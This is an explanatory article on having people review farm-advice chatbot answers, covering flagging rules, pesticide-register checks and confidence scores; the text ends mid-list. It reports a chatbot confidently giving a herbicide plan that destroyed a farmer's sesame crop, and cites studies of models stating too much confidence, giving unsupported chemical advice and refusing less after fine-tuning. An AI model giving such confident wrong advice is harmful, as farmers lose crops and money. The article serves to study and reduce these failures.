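# Human review of doubtful chatbot answers, with farm advice as the example

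## Farm advice from chatbots and the place of a human reviewer

Farm advisory chatbots answer farmers' questions about crops, pests, weather and prices, by phone or through an app. The answers come from a large language model, a program that generates text based on patterns in its training data. A wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one, so a service can have a person review the answers before or after it sends them. The reviewer may be an agronomist or an extension officer, a public or non-profit adviser who brings agricultural knowledge to farmers.

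On 10 July 2026, Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province, asked a chatbot for a plan to rid his sesame of weeds and insects by drone. He had been asking a chatbot about his crops for about a year. He was doubtful at first, but the answers on spraying and fertilising seemed sound, and in time he simply followed them. Reporters who later read his conversation log found that the plan combined two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, with two insecticides, according to the Chinese newspaper 新快报 in *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). Wu sprayed 150 mu, about 25 acres, without anyone checking the plan. By the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. The Star put the loss at 150,000 yuan, roughly $22,000, in *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026).

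The mistake was elementary. *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice*, from IBTimes UK, explains that fomesafen kills broad-leaved weeds in soybean fields, and sesame is also a broad-leaved plant. A pesticide shop near the farm told reporters that the product should not be used on sesame. Farm technicians added that even in other crops that tolerate it, the spray has to be aimed at the weeds and not cover the whole field. When Wu later asked the chatbot what had happened, it identified fomesafen as the cause. The knowledge that would have saved the crop was readily available, but nobody used it to check the plan before the drone sprayed the field.

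A line of small print at the top of the conversation warned that AI output may contain errors and needs checking, but Wu had never noticed it. He told the reporters that one reminder inside the answer would have been enough to stop him. That may be true, though after a year of good answers he might well have overlooked that too.

A human adviser was also available. According to 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), Anhui runs a free farm hotline, 12316, where technicians answer questions about pesticides and crop disease, and township stations have staff who can inspect fields. The chatbot was not connected to either service. 百姓关注 names the app as Doubao, but the AI Incident Database, in *Incident 1654*, treats the product as unconfirmed. The case shows that a bad answer can get from a chatbot to a field in less than a day without an expert seeing it, though one lost crop is not evidence of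 how often farm chatbots go wrong.

### Why the services exist

Wu could call a hotline, but many farmers have a much harder time reaching an adviser. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, give ratios of fewer than one extension officer to 750 farmers in India and fewer than one to 1,000 in Kenya, with large differences between regions. Their sources date from 2019 for India and 2012 for Kenya, so the present figures may differ, but only the order of magnitude matters here. If each of 1,000 farmers asked one question a week, their officer would face 200 questions every working day, with less than two and a half minutes for each and no time left to visit anyone.

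Timing and language widen the gap. The EkStep Foundation, which helped build one of the Indian services, points out that extension workers cannot reach every village when farmers need to make a decision, that printed guides are only useful to farmers who can read, and that call centres work mostly in Hindi.

Chatbots have moved quickly into that gap, most visibly in India. FarmerChat, a free app that the non-profit Digital Green launched there in October 2024, has reached more than one million users and works in five languages, according to The Better India. Farmers type, speak or send a photograph of the crop. The article describes agronomists who validate the app's advice, but it mentions no helpline for farmers whom the app refers to a person. It also reports that a grower with diseased mango saplings got an answer within seconds. Nobody could have reviewed the answer in that time, so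 the agronomists presumably check the source material or answers already sent.

The Indian government's own service, Bharat-VISTAAR, is newer and more ambitious, and opened in February 2026 with a budget of 1.5 billion rupees. A farmer can dial 155261 at any hour, from any phone, and talk to a software assistant named Bharati, or use an app or website instead. The Indian Express article *Bharat-VISTAAR, offering farmers crop support in their languages, goes live today* describes no hand-over from Bharati to a human adviser. Tech Observer reported that the government plans, in a later phase, to connect the platform to the extension networks that support farmers on the ground.

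The number of people who use Bharat-VISTAAR is harder to establish. In *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, advertises more than 140 million farmers "connected". It gives no count of callers and estimates that India has 110 million land-owning farmers, so the larger number is best read as an ambition. New languages have come more slowly than promised. Officials said in February that four more would join Hindi and English within three months, but at the end of June NITI Aayog still listed only those two. In November the state of Telangana moved to offer the service in Telugu, as Andhrajyothy reported in *ఏఐ ఆధారిత వ్యవసాయ సేవలకు 'భారత్‌ విస్తార్‌'* (2026). Any human review would also have to expand language by language, because each new language needs reviewers who read it.

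Farmers and field staff had downloaded MahaVISTAAR, Maharashtra's state service, more than 3 million times by August 2026, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), but downloads don't show how many people use it regularly. The Indian government had not comprehensively assessed what its farm AI services achieve, according to a minister's written reply to parliament in July, cited in IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

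India has a large pool of experts who answer farmers directly. On Kisan Sarathi, a separate government platform, a central server routes each farmer's call to a suitable expert, who can see the farmer's earlier questions and consult a database, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The network has 4,767 scientists for 29.5 million registered farmers, or about 6,200 farmers each, according to figures in IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). But farmers have sent only 1.92 million queries since July 2021, or roughly one per scientist every four or five days. These scientists have other jobs and may have little time to spare. A review scheme would need people like them, but it could use them only if it sent them a small share of the chatbots' answers.

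### One question, from speech to speech

Following a single question through a chatbot service shows where a reviewer could fit. Collis and colleagues describe five trial services, including FarmerChat, that teams built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the work, and the German development agency GIZ managed it. The services differ in detail but share a layout, which the paper illustrates with an imagined caller, a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya. The rains are late, and she asks in Swahili when to plant.

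1. A speech-recognition model turns her recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns that text into English, the language in which most of the services do their searching and writing.
3. A sorting step classes the question as one about beans that calls for a weather forecast, and the system fetches the forecast from an outside provider.
4. The language model receives the question and the forecast, and finds the relevant passages in the knowledge base, the vetted documents and facts from which the service is meant to answer. Here they are planting advice and planting calendars for beans in Kenya.
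5. From the passages and the forecast the model writes a reply in English. This is the draft answer: what the language model writes before anyone decides whether to send it or have it reviewed.
6. The translation model puts the draft into Swahili.
7. A speech-synthesis model turns the Swahili text into audio, and the farmer hears it.

All this takes 5 to 8 seconds in the example, which real services have found hard to achieve. All five teams struggled to keep spoken answers consistently under 5 seconds. One cut its average wait by a factor of 25, from what must have been about four minutes to just under 10 seconds, by measures such as hosting models inside the country and sending smaller audio files. A service trying to save single seconds has no time for a person to review an answer during a live call, so if review comes first, the caller has to get the answer in a later message or a call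 back.

Steps 4 and 5 make up retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches the knowledge base and the model answers from the passages found. A model can instead answer from what it learned in training or from the open web, as Wu's chatbot did. The company's customer service told reporters that the app has no knowledge base of its own and pieces its answers together from public information online.

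A knowledge base gives the people who run a service some control over what the model draws on, but it adds the work of reviewing documents as well as answers. Most of the five teams gathered dozens of sources, some more than a hundred, largely manuals and guidelines from research institutes and ministries. Qualified staff had to read through them and remove whatever was outdated or wrong. Collis and colleagues warn that retrieval is not a complete safeguard, since the search can return the wrong passage and the model can still invent things while it writes. If the search returned an accurate page on weed control in soybeans for a question about sesame, the model could produce much the same plan as in Wu's case.

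Errors can also occur before the question reaches the model. In one Hindi example from the trials, speech recognition transcribed the speaker's pronunciation of "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word, which the translation model rendered as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. In another, translation models translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as a word for money. A reviewer who sees only the English question and the English draft might approve a sensible paragraph about mosquitoes. To catch such errors, the reviewer needs the original recording or its transcript and has to understand the language. Translating the answer creates the same problem. If the reviewer approves the English draft, nobody has checked the Swahili that the farmer hears.

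Farmers seem to like the services. In a survey of more than 800 users of the five trials, the average net promoter score (the percentage who would warmly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not) was 60, against 46 for digital farm services worldwide. But the respondents were better educated than most smallholders, and satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, as with Wu, who was satisfied for a year. The survey is more useful as evidence of why correct answers fail. A third of the farmers had trouble understanding the information, and among those who had not acted on it, half said they lacked money or could not find supplies to buy. A local extension officer reading the draft answer might know something that isn't in any manual, such as that no shop in the district stocks the recommended product.

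### Four places for a person

A flag is a mark, set by a rule or a score, that sends a draft answer to a person. A service can also have people read every answer, or none until later, without using flags. That gives four basic arrangements. The workloads below assume the officer described earlier, who has 1,000 farmers and 200 questions a day.

1. **Review before sending.** A reviewer reads every draft answer before the farmer gets it. The farmer waits until a reviewer is free and has finished reading, however simple the question. The reviewer reads all 200 drafts a day, and the farmers feel any backlog directly.
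2. **Sending at once, with verification later.** The farmer gets the draft answer immediately and a correction afterwards if the reviewer finds a mistake. The wait is a few seconds, but the farmer may act before the correction arrives. The reviewer still reads all 200, though the work can move to a quieter hour.
3. **Review of flagged answers only.** Answers without a flag go straight out, and a reviewer reads the rest before they do. Most farmers wait seconds, and the few whose questions raise a flag wait for a person. If one draft in ten gets a flag, the reviewer reads 20 a day.
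4. **Audit afterwards.** Every answer goes out at once, and experts later read a random sample to learn how good the answers are. No farmer waits, and few of those with a wrong answer ever hear of it. The load is whatever the service chooses, four answers a day if it samples one in fifty.

Review before sending would very probably have saved Wu's sesame, since the error was obvious to a local shop. A day's delay in killing weeds would have mattered little compared with the 150,000 yuan at stake. Later verification would have helped only if it was finished before the drone flew that same day. An audit might have found the mistake in time to help another farmer.

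If experts reviewed only flagged answers, they would not have seen this plan unless it was flagged. It was detailed and confident, and nothing in its wording looked suspicious. A rule that flags any answer naming a herbicide would have stopped it, but a score that measured only how sure the model seemed might not have. A wrong answer that gets no flag reaches the farmer just as it would without reviewers, which is the weak point of the design. Services that rely on flags therefore have good reason to add a random audit, in which experts check a sample of unflagged answers.

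Selective review suits farm advice because farmers' questions differ widely in how much harm a delay or an error can do. A farmer asking for today's maize price needs a number now, and a slightly outdated one does limited harm. A spraying plan for 25 acres can usually wait until the afternoon, but a bad one can destroy the whole crop. Reviewing every draft, or none, treats both questions alike. With fewer than one officer per 750 or 1,000 farmers, a service that wants a person to see the dangerous answers in time has to send most of the others without review.

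Besides rules, the flagged-answers design uses a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely a draft answer is to be correct, and a threshold, the score below which an answer gets a flag. The whole path looks like this:

The chatbot's model drafts an answer to the farmer's question from the knowledge base. If a rule covers the question or the answer, the draft goes into a queue for human review. If no rule applies, the system compares the draft's confidence score with a threshold, and flags the draft and sends it to the same queue if the score is too low. Otherwise, the farmer gets the answer within seconds.


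QUEUE        The flagged answer waits for a free reviewer.
  |
  v
REVIEW       The reviewer approves, corrects or replaces it,
  |          and the farmer gets the result.
  v
CORRECTION   The service keeps the reviewer's changes
STORED       for use with later questions.
```

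## Rules that send a question to a person whatever the model's confidence

A rule flags a draft answer when the question or the draft has a specific feature, such as a missing crop name or an unapproved pesticide, no matter how sure the model seems. To write useful rules, a service first has to know where its errors come from, because a misheard question and a badly written answer need different checks.

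| Where the error arises | Example | Rule that can catch it | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "Wheat" becomes "village" | The speech-recognition score is low | Ask the farmer to confirm the question |
| Translation | "Paddy" becomes "money" | A crop or product name in the original is missing from the translation | Ask the farmer, or send it to a reviewer who knows the language |
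| Knowledge base | No document covers the disease | The search finds no passage on this crop and problem | Send it to a reviewer |
| Facts about the field | The farmer doesn't name the crop | A required field is empty | Ask the farmer |
| The model's own writing | The draft confidently gives ten times the right dose | The subject is on a list, or the product is not in the national register | Send it to a reviewer |

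### Misheard and mistranslated questions

In voice services, speech recognition may well cause more errors than the language model does. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) tested ten systems on 10,934 FarmerChat recordings made between June 2024 and February 2025. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The lowest rates were 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 35.1% in Odia.

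Some of those errors are harmless, such as swapping *makka* for *makai*, one of the most common in Hindi, since both mean maize. Others ruin the question, such as hearing *gehun* (wheat) as *gaon* (village). The team therefore had GPT-4o compare each language's best transcripts with human ones and judge whether a farmer would still get the right advice. In Hindi, it rated 18.4% of transcripts unusable and another 18.2% bad enough to change the advice. The combined share was 27% in Telugu and 50% in Odia. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgement, and newer systems may do better. But even if the true Hindi figure were half as high, more than one spoken question in six would reach the model with errors that lead to the wrong advice.

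Speech-recognition systems can usually give each transcript a confidence score, and a service can flag transcripts with low scores. This rule depends on the recogniser's confidence rather than the language model's. Chandrashekar and colleagues measured how often transcripts were wrong but not how well such scores identify the wrong ones, so a service would have to test that on its own recordings. A second voice on the recording is another warning sign. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in Hindi, keeping only the main speaker's words cut the error rate from 53.5% to 18.5%.

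Translation can then spoil a good transcript. In Kenya, Digital Green and two partners trained a speech recogniser for Gikuyu on recordings from more than 500 farmers. The recogniser was the best available at the time, but Collis and colleagues report much poorer results after a translation model turned its transcripts into English. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, and the translations changed with the accent marks in the transcript.

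A dictionary of variant spellings helps with the words that matter most. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali farm adviser for Bangladesh, where many farmers type Bengali in Latin letters. The researchers wrote 85 test requests about dangerous chemicals, sabotage or personal crises, using informal spellings and indirect wording. A filter that contained only formal terms stopped one of the 85. With a dictionary that matches "parakwat" to the weedkiller paraquat, for example, it stopped all 85 and let 15 harmless questions through. Real farmers will use spellings that the researchers didn't think of. A service could use the same kind of dictionary to check that every crop and product in the original question also appears in the translation.

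### Gaps in the knowledge base and missing facts

A rule that flags a gap in the knowledge base only when the search finds nothing will rarely flag one, because a search almost always finds something. Reza and colleagues ran 400 difficult questions through KrishokTech's search, which returns five passages for each. For 146 of them, at least one passage was about another crop and didn't mention the farmer's. Telling the search which crop to look for reduced this to 121. Filtering out passages about other crops then reduced it to zero, but that count relied on the filter's own list of crop names. When the team read 30 of the results by hand, four still mentioned crops missing from the list, such as carrot and sweet potato.

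All 400 questions had five passages after the filtering, so a rule that flags a question only when the search finds nothing would have flagged none of them. Matching the crop wasn't enough either, since only 20 of the 120 questions checked had a passage on the right disease among the five. The rule has to require a passage on both the farmer's crop and problem, which is harder to check automatically than whether the search found anything.

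Sometimes the knowledge base is adequate but the question leaves out details needed to answer it. Collis and colleagues encountered this problem when agronomists in Kenya and India wrote a "golden" set of 114 questions with reference answers to test language models. The set drew partly on 28,896 questions that farmers had put to the five trial services. The agronomists found it hard to write a non-trivial question with only one right answer, because the right advice depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied and what the farmer can afford. Without these details, a model can give advice that would suit another field but not the farmer's own.

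A required-field rule lists the facts that an answer needs and flags the question if one is missing. Of 200 real Bengali questions about treatments, 30 didn't name a crop. KrishokTech's rule stopped all 30 and let the other 170 continue. When the team gave a language model the same job, the model stopped only 10% of the questions, compared with the rule's 15%, and typically took about four seconds for each. The crop is the easiest fact to check. In a separate set of 140 invented questions that named a crop, 26 lacked another fact the system needed, such as the growth stage or the location.

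### Wrong answers stated with confidence

A model can still write something false when it has a clear question and the right passage. Researchers noticed this early. *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, a 2023 study in *Nature Food*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' advice on pesticides against fall armyworm, a maize pest, was ambiguous, and their advice on herbicides for Nigerian cassava growers was faulty. The study called for human experts in the design process. Much better models have since replaced both, so its findings are now mainly of historical interest.

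More recent results look better, but a small error rate persists. Collis and colleagues reported in January 2026 that agronomists rated several models' answers to the 114 golden questions very highly, with no significant differences between the models. They published ratings but no error rate, and the set is too small to estimate the rate of rare mistakes reliably. If one answer in a hundred were dangerous, 114 questions would produce only about one dangerous answer.

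Digital Green has a much larger golden set. It held 5,000 question-and-answer pairs for Bihar in April 2025 and 11,966 by the time Singh, Ganesh and colleagues wrote *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). They broke the experts' answers into 110,723 "golden facts", each a single piece of advice such as one dose and its timing. They then fine-tuned several models (trained them further) on these facts and tested them on questions held back from the training.

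GPT-4o Mini gave 26.2% of the facts the experts considered necessary before fine-tuning and 50.3% afterwards. But the share of its statements that matched an expert fact fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. An unmatched statement isn't necessarily wrong, since the experts may not have included it. Contradictions are a better measure of danger. On 200 pesticide questions, 3.2% of the ordinary models' answers contradicted the experts, compared with 1.4% of those from fine-tuned models paired with a second model that rewrote the facts as friendly advice. The difference is about six answers versus three, which could easily be chance. Doses more than twice the recommended amount appeared at most twice in any condition.

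*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) reports somewhat higher rates in a Bengali test built from government farm publications. Even when each model received the correct passage with a question about treatment, between 4.05% (Gemma 4 26B) and 7.00% (GPT-OSS-120B) of answers contained chemical advice that the source didn't support. Without the passage, the rate for one Gemini 2.5 model reached 15.9%. Most of the models in these tests are small or no longer new, so a service with a stronger model may see fewer errors.

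Adding these percentages to the speech errors also wouldn't give a total for a whole service, because each study used different questions. Kpodo (2026) points out in *Beyond the model* that most benchmarking concentrates on technical scores and neglects how the whole advisory system performs.

### Subject lists and the pesticide register

To catch errors the model makes confidently, a rule has to send questions to a person based on their subject. It should cover the topics where a mistake does the most harm, which for most farm services are the choice and dose of pesticides, drugs for animals, and human poisoning.

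KrishokTech applies such a list before the model writes anything. It refers questions about certain dangerous chemicals to Bangladesh's farm call centre and questions about poisoning or self-harm to the emergency number. Its rules stopped nine of 200 ordinary farmer questions. Eight were outside the system's scope, such as questions on livestock, and one was a false alarm.

That is a light load for reviewers, but only because the list is narrow. If a service flagged every answer about pesticides, Singh and colleagues' results suggest that about 97 in every 100 flagged answers would not contradict expert advice. Nearly all the review time would go to answers without a dangerous error, though reviewers might still improve some of them.

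A list can also include topics where the service is known to be weak. Singh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini averaged 61% on irrigation but only 23% on when to harvest vegetables, using a measure that combines completeness with accuracy. These scores are rough because each combination of crop and topic had only about 11 questions, but a gap that large is a good reason to send vegetable harvest questions to a person for now.

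Checking only the question isn't enough. In the Chuzhou case, Wu asked about weeds and insects, and the herbicide that killed his sesame appeared only in the answer. The service therefore has to check the draft too, and for pesticides it can use the national register, the government's list of approved products and the crops on which farmers may use them. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, built this kind of check into an advisory system for Ghana, where officers' edits to the drafts were mostly about pesticides and doses. Applied to the Chuzhou plan, it would work roughly like this:

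1. A program picks out the active ingredient, crop, growth stage and dose from the draft. Here the ingredient is fomesafen, the crop is sesame and the plants are seedlings.
2. It sends the register a database query: find a row where the ingredient is fomesafen, the crop is sesame, the growth stage is seedling and the registration is current.
3. If no row meets all four conditions, the system flags the draft.
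4. If there is a matching row, the program compares the dose in the draft with the maximum in that row and flags the draft if the dose is too high.

The database query succeeds only if all the conditions hold in the same row. An ordinary text search is much worse at checking this, since it may return a page about soybeans for a question about sesame.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,240 simulated pest reports, counting an answer as compliant only if it met every rule. The small model gpt-5.4-nano gave compliant answers 62% of the time on its own, 71% with text passages and 83% when it could query the database. A larger language model judged the answers. In an earlier trial it had spotted 16 of 19 drafts that extension officers had corrected, so the figures are approximate.

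The remaining 17% probably arise because the model can look up the right row and still write something else. Extra model calls to criticise and rewrite the draft raised compliance to 89%, but the time within which 95% of answers were ready rose from 14.8 to 28.6 seconds.

A fixed program can check a finished draft far faster. KrishokTech's dose check typically takes about five milliseconds. In a test with 350 errors that researchers planted, it caught every overdose and underdose, but only 85% of wrong chemicals, 73% of wrong units and 65% of invented waiting periods before harvest. The program deletes the offending sentence and sends the rest. This can leave the farmer with advice that lacks a dose, so flagging the answer for review seems better where a reviewer is available.

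Even a perfect register check can show only that farmers are allowed to use a fungicide on potatoes, not that this farmer's potatoes have a fungus. The register also has to be up to date. Singh and colleagues note that pesticide approvals and pest resistance can change within one to three years.

### ASHABot, a service with one rule

The clearest test of a purely rule-based design is *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024), a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, who visit families to advise on pregnancy, childcare and vaccination. GPT-4 answers their questions from documents chosen by doctors. If it can't find an answer there, it replies "I don't know", and the system forwards the question to the nurses who supervise the health workers. All other answers go directly to the health workers. An earlier chatbot on the same software had sent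 every answer to an expert, but these nurses were too busy for that.

The nurses have only 18 months of training, so the team didn't want to depend on any one of them. The system waits for at least three relevant replies and sends back the majority answer. If there are fewer than three, or a tie, it asks more nurses. If each nurse were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time.

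In the pilot, from March to May 2024, test users asked 374 questions and marked the answers. They judged 273 right and complete, 17 right but incomplete and 9 wrong. The other 75 got "I don't know", so the rule flagged one question in five. Most of those 75 weren't especially hard, but the system had transcribed or translated them wrongly, for example by turning ASHA, the health workers' job title, into "hope", its meaning in Hindi. The nurses would have had to answer questions that the chatbot could probably have handled if the system had transcribed and translated them correctly.

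The rule could not have caught the nine wrong answers, because the model never answered "I don't know" and so no nurse saw the questions. Three of the nine arose because the government's own documents disagreed, for instance on doses. Nine wrong answers out of 299 is 3%, but the true rate may be higher, since field staff marked the answers. Two doctors who scored separate samples gave average accuracy ratings of 94% and 85%.

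Twenty health workers and 15 nurses then used the system for 107 days, and its review process largely failed. The health workers asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the system answered "I don't know" to 264 of them. It sent the nurses 6,915 requests for help, about 461 each, and they agreed to answer 1,491, or 22%. Each question received 2.28 replies on average, short of the required three, and only 19 of the 264 questions got a consensus answer.

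It was also slow. A nurse took 31 hours on average to reply, and an agreed answer took 59 hours to reach the health worker, who had usually found the answer some other way by then.

Ramjee and colleagues interviewed ten of the nurses to find out why. The nurses got nothing for the extra work, and some thought the questions were too basic. Some ignored questions they couldn't answer because they were afraid of showing on the record that they didn't know. Others couldn't tell what the health worker meant. One health worker asked about a dose without saying whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. In another question, the system had transcribed the BCG vaccine as "BCC", and the nurse assumed it was a vaccine she had never heard of. The nurses could play the original recording, which sometimes made the question clearer, but they had no way to ask the health worker a question in return.

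A farm service that pays its agronomists and accepts a single reply might do much better, but the problem of trust would remain. The health workers trusted ASHABot partly because it told them when it had no answer, and over time they checked its answers less. Answering "I don't know" to some questions therefore makes people more likely to believe the wrong answers that the rule lets through.

### When to ask the farmer instead

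Many of the questions that the nurses ignored needed only one more word from the person who had asked. The right step depends on who has the missing information. The farmer knows the crop, the place and what they meant to say, and the agronomist knows the treatment. If the question doesn't name the crop, an agronomist who receives it will have to ask the farmer, hours later.

KrishokTech shows the farmer a set of crop names to choose from, including when a photograph and the text disagree, for example when a farmer sends a picture of a rice leaf with a question about potato disease. It gives no chemical advice until the farmer picks a crop. In tests it detected 453 of 454 such conflicts and raised no false alarms on 454 matching pairs, though the researchers had constructed 400 of the conflicts.

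Farmers won't answer a long questionnaire, so the service should first ask for the fact that would improve the advice most. The KrishokChat benchmark of Reza and colleagues ranks six missing facts by their expected value of perfect information. This is the value of the best advice once the fact is known, averaged over the possible answers, minus the value of the best advice without it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the crop is maize and a 40% chance that it is rice, and each needs a different treatment. Count right advice as 1 and wrong advice as 0. Guessing maize scores 0.6 on average and knowing the crop scores 1, so asking about the crop gains 0.4. If the same treatment is right at nine out of ten equally likely growth stages, asking about the stage gains at most 0.1, so the service should ask about the crop.

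Asking the farmer for more information has limits. A farmer may not know the name of the disease or the growth stage, and a photograph may then be more useful to the reviewer than another question. Someone who reports that a child has swallowed pesticide should get an emergency number before any follow-up questions. A question about a pesticide dose still needs a reviewer after the farmer has named the crop, but the reviewer then has enough information to answer it.

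### What rules do well and badly

The main advantage of rules is that people can inspect them. If a farmer complains, the service can look up which rule sent the question to a person, or see that no rule applied. An agronomist who has never trained a model can then suggest a better rule. Most rules also need no calibration, so a new service can flag every mention of paraquat on its first day. A confidence score is useful only after someone has checked many scores against whether the answers were correct.

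Rules also stay the same when the model changes, which matters because training can make a model less cautious. In an exploratory test, Reza and colleagues found that fine-tuning on farm questions made their KrishokChat model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. A filter outside the model would have kept blocking the same requests.

These rules are crude. A broad rule on pesticides flags many sound answers, and a narrow one misses whatever its writers didn't think of. The KrishokTech team tried 280 requests designed to draw out unsafe advice, and 30 succeeded even with safety instructions in the prompt. The rules would have stopped 17 of those, but the other 13 matched no pattern on the list. An ordinary wrong answer about when to harvest tomatoes wouldn't match one either, unless someone had already found that the service answered tomato questions badly and added a rule for them.

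## Measuring how sure the model is of an answer

A confidence score covers questions that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as when to harvest tomatoes. Researchers have devised dozens of ways to compute one. Most use the model's own behaviour to measure how strongly the model favours an answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. The main types differ in what they need and how many model calls they make. The table counts calls beyond the one that writes the draft answer, and assumes ten drafts wherever a method repeats the question.

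| Score | What the service needs | Extra model calls | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model's provider | None | A long wrong name scores high |
| Stated percentage | A prompt | None, or one short call | The figure is too high |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The text of ten answers | Nine | The model repeats one mistake ten times |
| Semantic entropy | The ten answers and a small model that compares meanings | Nine, plus up to 45 comparisons | The same, or two wordings of one answer count as two |
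| Classifier on internal states | Access to the model's inner workings and many graded answers | None | Questions unlike those it learned from |
| Second model as judge | Another language model | One | Both models make the same mistake |
| Support from retrieved passages | The passages and a model to compare them with the draft | One, or one per claim | The passage concerns another crop |

### Scores from a single draft

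A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest confidence score averages the probabilities of the tokens in the draft. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, show how that average can mislead. In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote in five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the other four were very likely once it was written, which raised the average to 0.754. Many pesticide names are just as long, so farm answers probably have the same problem.

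A wrong dose could ruin the crop, but averaging token probabilities over a whole draft can hide a low probability for the dose, because the number takes up so little of the text. Suppose a draft has 100 tokens, and 99 of them have an average probability of 0.95. If the token for the dose has a probability of only 0.40, the average for the whole draft is still 0.94.

A service can also ask the model how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its own answer and asks for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be too high. *CLSGen* (2026) cites several studies that found systematic overconfidence, including the standard early one, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) by Xiong and colleagues.

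Kadavath and colleagues introduced a variant called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The service asks the model whether the proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. This requires one short extra call and access to token probabilities.

A classifier can assess an answer from the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading and writing, without asking the model anything. Experts grade many answers as right or wrong, and the classifier, a small program, learns which patterns in those numbers tend to go with wrong answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) severely criticise confidence scores in *Position*, but they approve of this one because it draws on people's judgements of correctness. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers can also train such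 a classifier to predict semantic entropy (explained below) from a single run, so the model doesn't have to produce repeated drafts.

The classifier only works if the service has access to the model's internals. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) tested one on nine models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, all with published weights. A service that rents a closed model usually lacks this access. This rules out many other scores too, since only 11 of the 27 methods that Ren and colleagues compared work from the model's text alone.

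### Scores from repeated drafts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a service asks a model for a spray dose ten times, and the model answers 30 ml seven times, 60 ml twice and 15 ml once. Agreement, which researchers call self-consistency, is the share of answers that match the most common one, here 0.7.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread. A small model first groups the drafts by meaning, so that "30 ml" and "thirty millilitres" count as one answer. If *p* is the share of drafts in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups:

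0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten identical answers have zero entropy, and ten different ones have ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how the minority answers are split. If the other three drafts had given three different doses, agreement would still be 0.7, but entropy would rise to 0.94 nats.

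Kuhn and colleagues proposed the method in 2023. A version by Farquhar and colleagues (2024) counts drafts as in the example, and *SENECA* (2026) lists that version among the methods that work without token probabilities. When the answer is only a dose, the extra grouping step hardly seems worthwhile, since a program can compare numbers exactly. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) argues more generally for using agreement, because it reflects much the same variation with less computation.

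Ten drafts are also a small sample. If the model would give 30 ml in 70% of a very large number of drafts, the agreement in a batch of ten would typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.14. The service could easily measure 0.6 for one farmer and 0.8 for the next, even though both asked the same question. Running the drafts in parallel keeps the wait short, but the service still pays for all ten.

The more serious problem is that ten identical answers may all be wrong. If the knowledge base contains an outdated dose, the model may well repeat it every time, giving an agreement of 1 and an entropy of zero. Chen and colleagues argue that nearly all the popular scores have this flaw, since a stable answer shows only that the model is consistent. In a medical example from Ren and colleagues, a patient reported only a fever. The model repeatedly diagnosed flu because flu is so common in its training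 data, although a cold or pneumonia was also possible. A farm model could likewise diagnose a nitrogen shortage every time it is asked about yellow maize leaves.

Models often give varying answers when they don't know something, and the test results below show that such scores are much better than chance. Chen and colleagues therefore probably overstate when they call the scores blind to facts. But the errors the scores miss are the ones the model repeats most consistently, so asking an eleventh time won't reveal them.

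### Checking the draft against something else

A second language model can act as a judge. It reads the question and the draft and returns a probability that the draft is correct, which costs one call. The main reason to use a judge from another company is that it may fail on different questions from the model that wrote the draft. But both models have probably learned from many of the same web pages, and if those pages recommend a banned product, the judge may approve it too. The judge in Li and colleagues' Ghana trial spotted most of the drafts that officers had corrected, but a useful judge must also leave sound drafts alone, which can't be tested using only bad drafts.

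The remaining option is to check the draft against documents, most obviously by checking whether the retrieved passages support each statement. This catches doses that the model invented, but an accurate summary of a page about the wrong crop would pass.

Ren and colleagues built a medical system, MedConf, that deals with part of this problem by searching again, this time for the answer. It works in four steps:

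1. The model makes a diagnosis, for example appendicitis from stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever.
2. The system searches medical texts for appendicitis and retrieves the 15 most relevant passages.
3. The model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a grade of importance.
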